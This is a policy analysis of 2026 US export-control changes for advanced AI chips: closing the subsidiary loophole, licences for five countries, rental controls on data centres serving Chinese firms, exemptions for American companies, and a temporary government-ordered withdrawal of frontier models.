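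On 29 May 2026 an anonymous memo called "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Two days later, on a Sunday, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) posted guidance on its website. BIS (2026) reasoned that the promise not to enforce the Diffusion Rule had never covered the headquarters test, because the test predated the rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) described the guidance as closing an ambiguity that the rollback had created.

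If BIS was right, every unlicensed sale to these subsidiaries had been illegal, though the sellers had some excuse if the rollback had created an ambiguity. Tech Times, citing Bloomberg, reported that Trump's officials spent the following week arguing over whether their policy had opened a gap. The analyst Chris McGuire blamed the non-enforcement policy, according to Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy*.

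BIS had the better argument about what officials intended. On the day they dropped the Diffusion Rule, they also warned companies against training models for Chinese military purposes, which would have been strange if they meant to let Chinese subsidiaries buy chips. BIS's argument about the text was weaker, because the test was by then part of the rule the agency had promised not to enforce. Officials probably dropped the rule without working out which older controls it contained.

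BIS also told genuine data centre operators that they could keep using the chips they had "until further notice". Hogan Lovells read this as covering chips that had arrived without a valid licence. This leniency is a little surprising if the law had been clear all along, though BIS may not have wanted to shut down data centres that other customers relied on. Sellers got no similar assurance and could still face penalties for past shipments.

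Nobody has established how many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought this way. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that the sales might have gone on for almost a year, and Tom's Hardware relayed a claim of hundreds of thousands of chips. If that is right and most were Blackwell chips, the gap may have mattered as much as smuggling: 200,000 B300s would have about as much computing power as 760,000 H100s, more than Epoch AI's median estimate of the total smuggled into China by the end of 2025. But Washington can monitor chips in Malaysia more easily than chips in Shenzhen.

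The guidance did not settle which buyers count as Chinese. The 2023 wording referred to a buyer's "ultimate parent company", and exporters had wondered whether a buyer could have more than one. BIS used the plural in its guidance. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* says this might prolong the debate. The question matters for joint ventures, such as a Singapore data centre that a Chinese company and a Malaysian company own equally.

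### What BIS removed and what it kept

In the 2026 rule, BIS removed the worldwide licence requirement and most of what came with it, including the country caps and the quotas for validated users. It also deleted ECCN 4E091, the entry for model weights, and restored the older licence requirements for groups of countries that include Vietnam and Saudi Arabia.

When BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, it kept the licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide jurisdiction over advanced chips made abroad. Morrison Foerster called this partial repeal a major development. An advanced chip made in Taiwan for a customer in India therefore remains under American export law, even though sending it there requires no licence. The 2026 rule also lets the commerce secretary add countries to the new list of five after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.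 BIS gave up the worldwide quotas, but it can still impose a licence requirement on almost any country at short notice.

The power to add countries makes the repeal weaker evidence of a change in intentions than it seems. An administration that had decided never to restrict friendly countries again would have had little use for the power. But keeping it had no downside, and officials may have wanted it only in case smugglers moved their business from Malaysia to, say, the Philippines.

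### Licences for five countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security chose Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because, according to the rule's summary, they had a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". A few pages later, the bureau called the risk "unacceptable", a much stronger word. The difference makes it unclear how bad a country's record has to be before the secretary adds it to the list.

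The case against Malaysia and Singapore is fairly strong. China has recorded far more server imports from Malaysia than Malaysia has recorded exporting to China. Ang (2026) reported in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through its subsidiaries in the region. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Indonesian officials who inspected its local subsidiary found unused server racks with no chips in them, which suggests nobody ever installed the chips there. Brazil is harder to explain, since these reports concern Southeast Asia.

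The exemption for American companies covers any buyer that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in the United States. Microsoft's Malaysian subsidiary can therefore receive any number of chips without a licence. The exemption requires a monthly report, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), and Morrison Foerster noted that the company shipping the chips has to file it.

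Companies from allied countries do not share the exemption. A German company can buy as many chips as it likes for a data centre in Frankfurt or Mumbai, but needs a licence for one in Kuala Lumpur. Under the Diffusion Rule, that company could have applied for universal validated status and built in Malaysia on almost the same terms as an American one.

Small buyers in the five countries may also be worse off than under the Diffusion Rule. Its low-volume exception would have let a university in São Paulo buy chips without a licence. BIS seems to have removed that exception, so the university now needs a licence unless another exception applies.

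The 2026 rule also makes it harder for companies in these countries to have their own AI chips made. A foundry must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data centre chip unless the designer has American approval or the foundry can show otherwise. BIS removed some of the ways a foundry can show this for designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips. This addresses McGuire's warning in June that Chinese subsidiaries might order chips directly from TSMC. It will also make it harder for honest designers, such as a Malaysian start-up that has trouble buying Nvidia's chips, to replace them with their own.

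### Data centres that serve Chinese companies

Before November 2026, renting out computing power did not count as an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (Wiley, 2026) traces this position to an advisory opinion that BIS issued in January 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014. A Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could therefore rent one in Malaysia, as long as it avoided the military uses that BIS had warned about in May 2025.

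BIS left most of that position alone and regulated the chips instead of the rental. Anyone who ships, resells or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. If a data centre takes on such customers after receiving its chips, its owner or operator has to get the licence. Data centres that already had these customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", which is a serious threat to a company that needs to keep buying new chips.

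BIS set the limit far below what a company needs to train a leading model. Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s or 200 B300s, which would need only about half a megawatt to a megawatt of power. CSIS had expected ByteDance alone to lease at least 600 times as much capacity in Malaysia. At 40% of their rated speed, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

The low limit makes more sense if BIS also wanted to restrict running finished models, and the preamble does mention "training or running". The low limit also leaves a safety margin in case customers split their rentals among several providers. Morrison Foerster explained that BIS counts data centres together if they are networked to share work as a single system. A Chinese company could still rent 750 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers. It would struggle to train one large model on them,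 but it could run smaller ones for a great many users.

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. ByteDance is an obvious beneficiary because of TikTok. The exemption depends on what the customer does with the chips, and a customer can often use the same chips to recommend videos during the day and train a language model at night. BIS therefore has to rely on data centres to watch their customers closely.

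It will review licence applications for these data centres case by case, whereas it normally refuses to let Chinese companies buy chips for their own data centres outside China. A Chinese company might therefore get permission to rent chips in Malaysia that it would not normally be allowed to buy. The Diffusion Rule's drafters also distinguished between services and the means of providing them for middle-tier companies, though they were far more generous with services than the current policy is.

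This control does not exempt American providers. If Oracle wanted to rent 5,000 H100s in Malaysia to a Chinese AI company, it would face the same requirement as a Malaysian competitor. Morrison Foerster also warned that BIS had made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of data centres that served Chinese customers before the rule. Providers who relied on the 2009 opinion have good reason to contest those assertions.

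### The official reasons and the first reactions

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presented the rule as a way to stop companies from using rented computers to get around existing limits on shipping chips. It said the United States remained committed to promoting "the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes". In the preamble, it named weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the dangers, and called the control on data centres a "logical extension" of earlier ones. BIS had used the same phrase for the Diffusion Rule under Biden. Almost any new control extends an older one, so the phrase does little to show how far either administration meant to go.

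BIS released the rule days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive following reports of a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Nvidia reinstated him later that month, according to NPR. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal may explain the rule's date, but probably not most of its content. Officials had drafted licence requirements for Malaysia and Thailand in 2025, and they are unlikely to have written all 132 pages in a week.

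The rule's authorship was also unusual. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS would have had little reason to mention this if it had been proud of the rule, so the announcement supports the view that officials had spent much of the previous eighteen months disagreeing about what should replace the Diffusion Rule.

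John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he said that "our most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". That was true of Nvidia's newest chips, but BIS had been willing to license the H200 for China since January.

Singapore's government mainly defended its reputation. Two ministries said in a joint statement that Singapore did not condone companies using their association with it to evade other countries' export controls, AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reported. The ministries were also asking the United States how to arrange "trusted access" for Singapore companies. By 18 November the two governments had agreed to follow up on such arrangements, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up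 on arrangements* (2026). This agreement committed neither government to much, but it was more than Poland got from Biden's officials in January 2025.

Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country was "prepared" for the rule, did not want to become a hub for shipments to China, and would look at data centres more closely, Ang reported. Indonesia was asking its industry about the likely effects. None of these three governments is reported to have objected as sharply as Poland objected to the Diffusion Rule. They may have found a complaint about smuggling easier to accept than a rank given without explanation. They also had reason to be careful, because BIS had threatened countries that tolerated evasion with more licence requirements, a lower rank in the export control system and restrictions on their exports to the United States.

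The terms could still change, because BIS will accept comments on the 2026 rule until 19 January 2027. BIS issued the rule, like the Diffusion Rule, as an interim final rule without first asking for comments.

### How the 2026 rule compares with the Diffusion Rule

| Case | Diffusion Rule | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Indian company building in India | Small orders free; larger ones under the country cap or a validated user's quota | No licence and no limit |
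| Malaysian company building in Malaysia | Same terms as in India | Licence needed; no published quota |
| American company building in Malaysia | Up to 7% of its worldwide computing, with universal status | No licence and no limit, with monthly reports |
| German company building in Malaysia | Up to 7% of its worldwide computing, with universal status | Licence needed; no published quota |
| Chinese company renting chips abroad | Limits on training the largest models | Licence needed if the data centre provides more than 12 million TPP to such customers, except for recommender systems |
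| Middle-tier company seeking closed frontier weights | Presumption of denial | No standing control |

India gained the most from the change, because Reliance can now fill its planned campus without seeking US approval. Malaysia's position is harder to judge. It has lost a published quota that a validated company could have planned around. The new licences have no ceiling, so BIS could approve far more than 320,000 H100 equivalents for one company, but it could also approve none.

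American companies gained in both countries. In Malaysia, the 7% limit that threatened Oracle's plans is gone, and Oracle's local competitors have to apply for licences.

### Distrust of transit points or a preference for American owners

The exemption for American companies could mean that officials distrusted buyers in these five countries, or that they wanted Americans to own the computing there. The evidence suggests that both are partly true.

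Distrust explains the choice of countries better than a wish for American ownership does. If officials had wanted American ownership everywhere, they would have required local companies in India, Poland and Switzerland to get licences too. Instead, they let those companies buy chips without limit, in a year when American cloud companies would have welcomed the chips. They also applied the control on Chinese customers to American providers, restricting American business to prevent something they feared.

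Distrust explains the exemption much less well. A Japanese company's data centre in Kuala Lumpur is under the same police and customs officers as an American one there. BIS would let the Japanese company buy unlimited chips for Osaka, so it evidently trusts the company. Japan was also on Biden's short list of countries with good protection against diversion.

Officials could answer that they can inspect an American company's records and prosecute its managers. That is a good reason to prefer an American company to a little-known one like Megaspeed, but a weaker reason to prefer it to a large Japanese or German company, which Washington could punish severely by cutting off its supply of chips. BIS could have extended the exemption to companies from close allies and kept almost all of the security benefit.

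Officials may have exempted American cloud companies simply to avoid another fight, without caring much who owned the data centres in Malaysia. Governments generally dislike burdening their own companies, and the cloud companies had complained loudly about the limits in the Diffusion Rule. The government gave up little by granting the exemption, so the exemption alone cannot show a strong preference for American owners.

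The July rule on the Emirates makes the preference more believable, because it requires G42 to renew its permission unless it becomes American. Twice in five months, officials used American ownership to decide who could avoid a licence in a country they did not fully trust. If BIS soon responds to Singapore's request for trusted access by giving well-run Singapore companies the same freedom as American ones, distrust was probably the main reason for excluding them.

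### Taking models away

The weights control never stopped an export, because BIS never enforced it. The conduct of Trump's officials in the summer of 2026 suggests that they cared which foreigners had access to frontier models, although the control's repeal alone would suggest that they cared little.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. These were presumably Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had announced on 9 June. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. That same month, Trump issued an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. An October 2026 Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the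 Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argued that the result was a licensing system in practice.

It is unclear which export control applied to Anthropic's models. ECCN 4E091 was still in the regulations in June, but BIS had promised not to enforce it. It also covered copies of the weights, which most of Anthropic's customers never receive because they use its models only as a service. According to Wiley, BIS had long held that a foreigner's use of software on an American server is not an export if they cannot download it. On that view, a hospital in Nairobi that used Claude through an API was not receiving an export.

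Commerce must therefore have set that view aside for these models or relied on another power under the export control law. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about its framework for testing models, which makes this harder to check.

The legal basis affects who the order was aimed at. Export controls apply to users abroad and to foreign nationals in the United States, but normally not to Americans at home. A company that can't check every customer's nationality might still have to withdraw a model from all of them, even if the order was meant only to keep it from foreigners. Europeans therefore had at least some reason to worry about their access, which Virkkunen was defending that same month.

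Fear of what the models could do is the simplest explanation. The withdrawal lasted 19 days, which is about right for a safety review and much too short for a plan to reserve the best models for Americans. This explanation would be stronger if foreign customers got the models back on the same day and the same terms as American ones. The request to OpenAI makes it less likely that officials acted only because of a quarrel with Anthropic.

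Even so, the withdrawal is stronger evidence than the repeal, because it required a sacrifice. Officials were evidently willing to take a product away from a leading American company and its customers, even while promoting American AI abroad, to control access to a frontier model for at least a few weeks. The repeal required no sacrifice, since it removed a control they had never used.

In June 2026, Commerce also went further than Biden's rule by interrupting API access, which Biden's BIS had not restricted. It used an order to one company, without a published threshold or list of countries, so no customer could have known in advance which models were at risk.

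Customers who ran published models on their own chips were not affected, and many of the best published models were Chinese. Anyone who depended on Anthropic's newest models had to wait until July or use weaker models. Since November, a Malaysian company has needed an American licence if it wants to avoid this risk by buying its own advanced chips.
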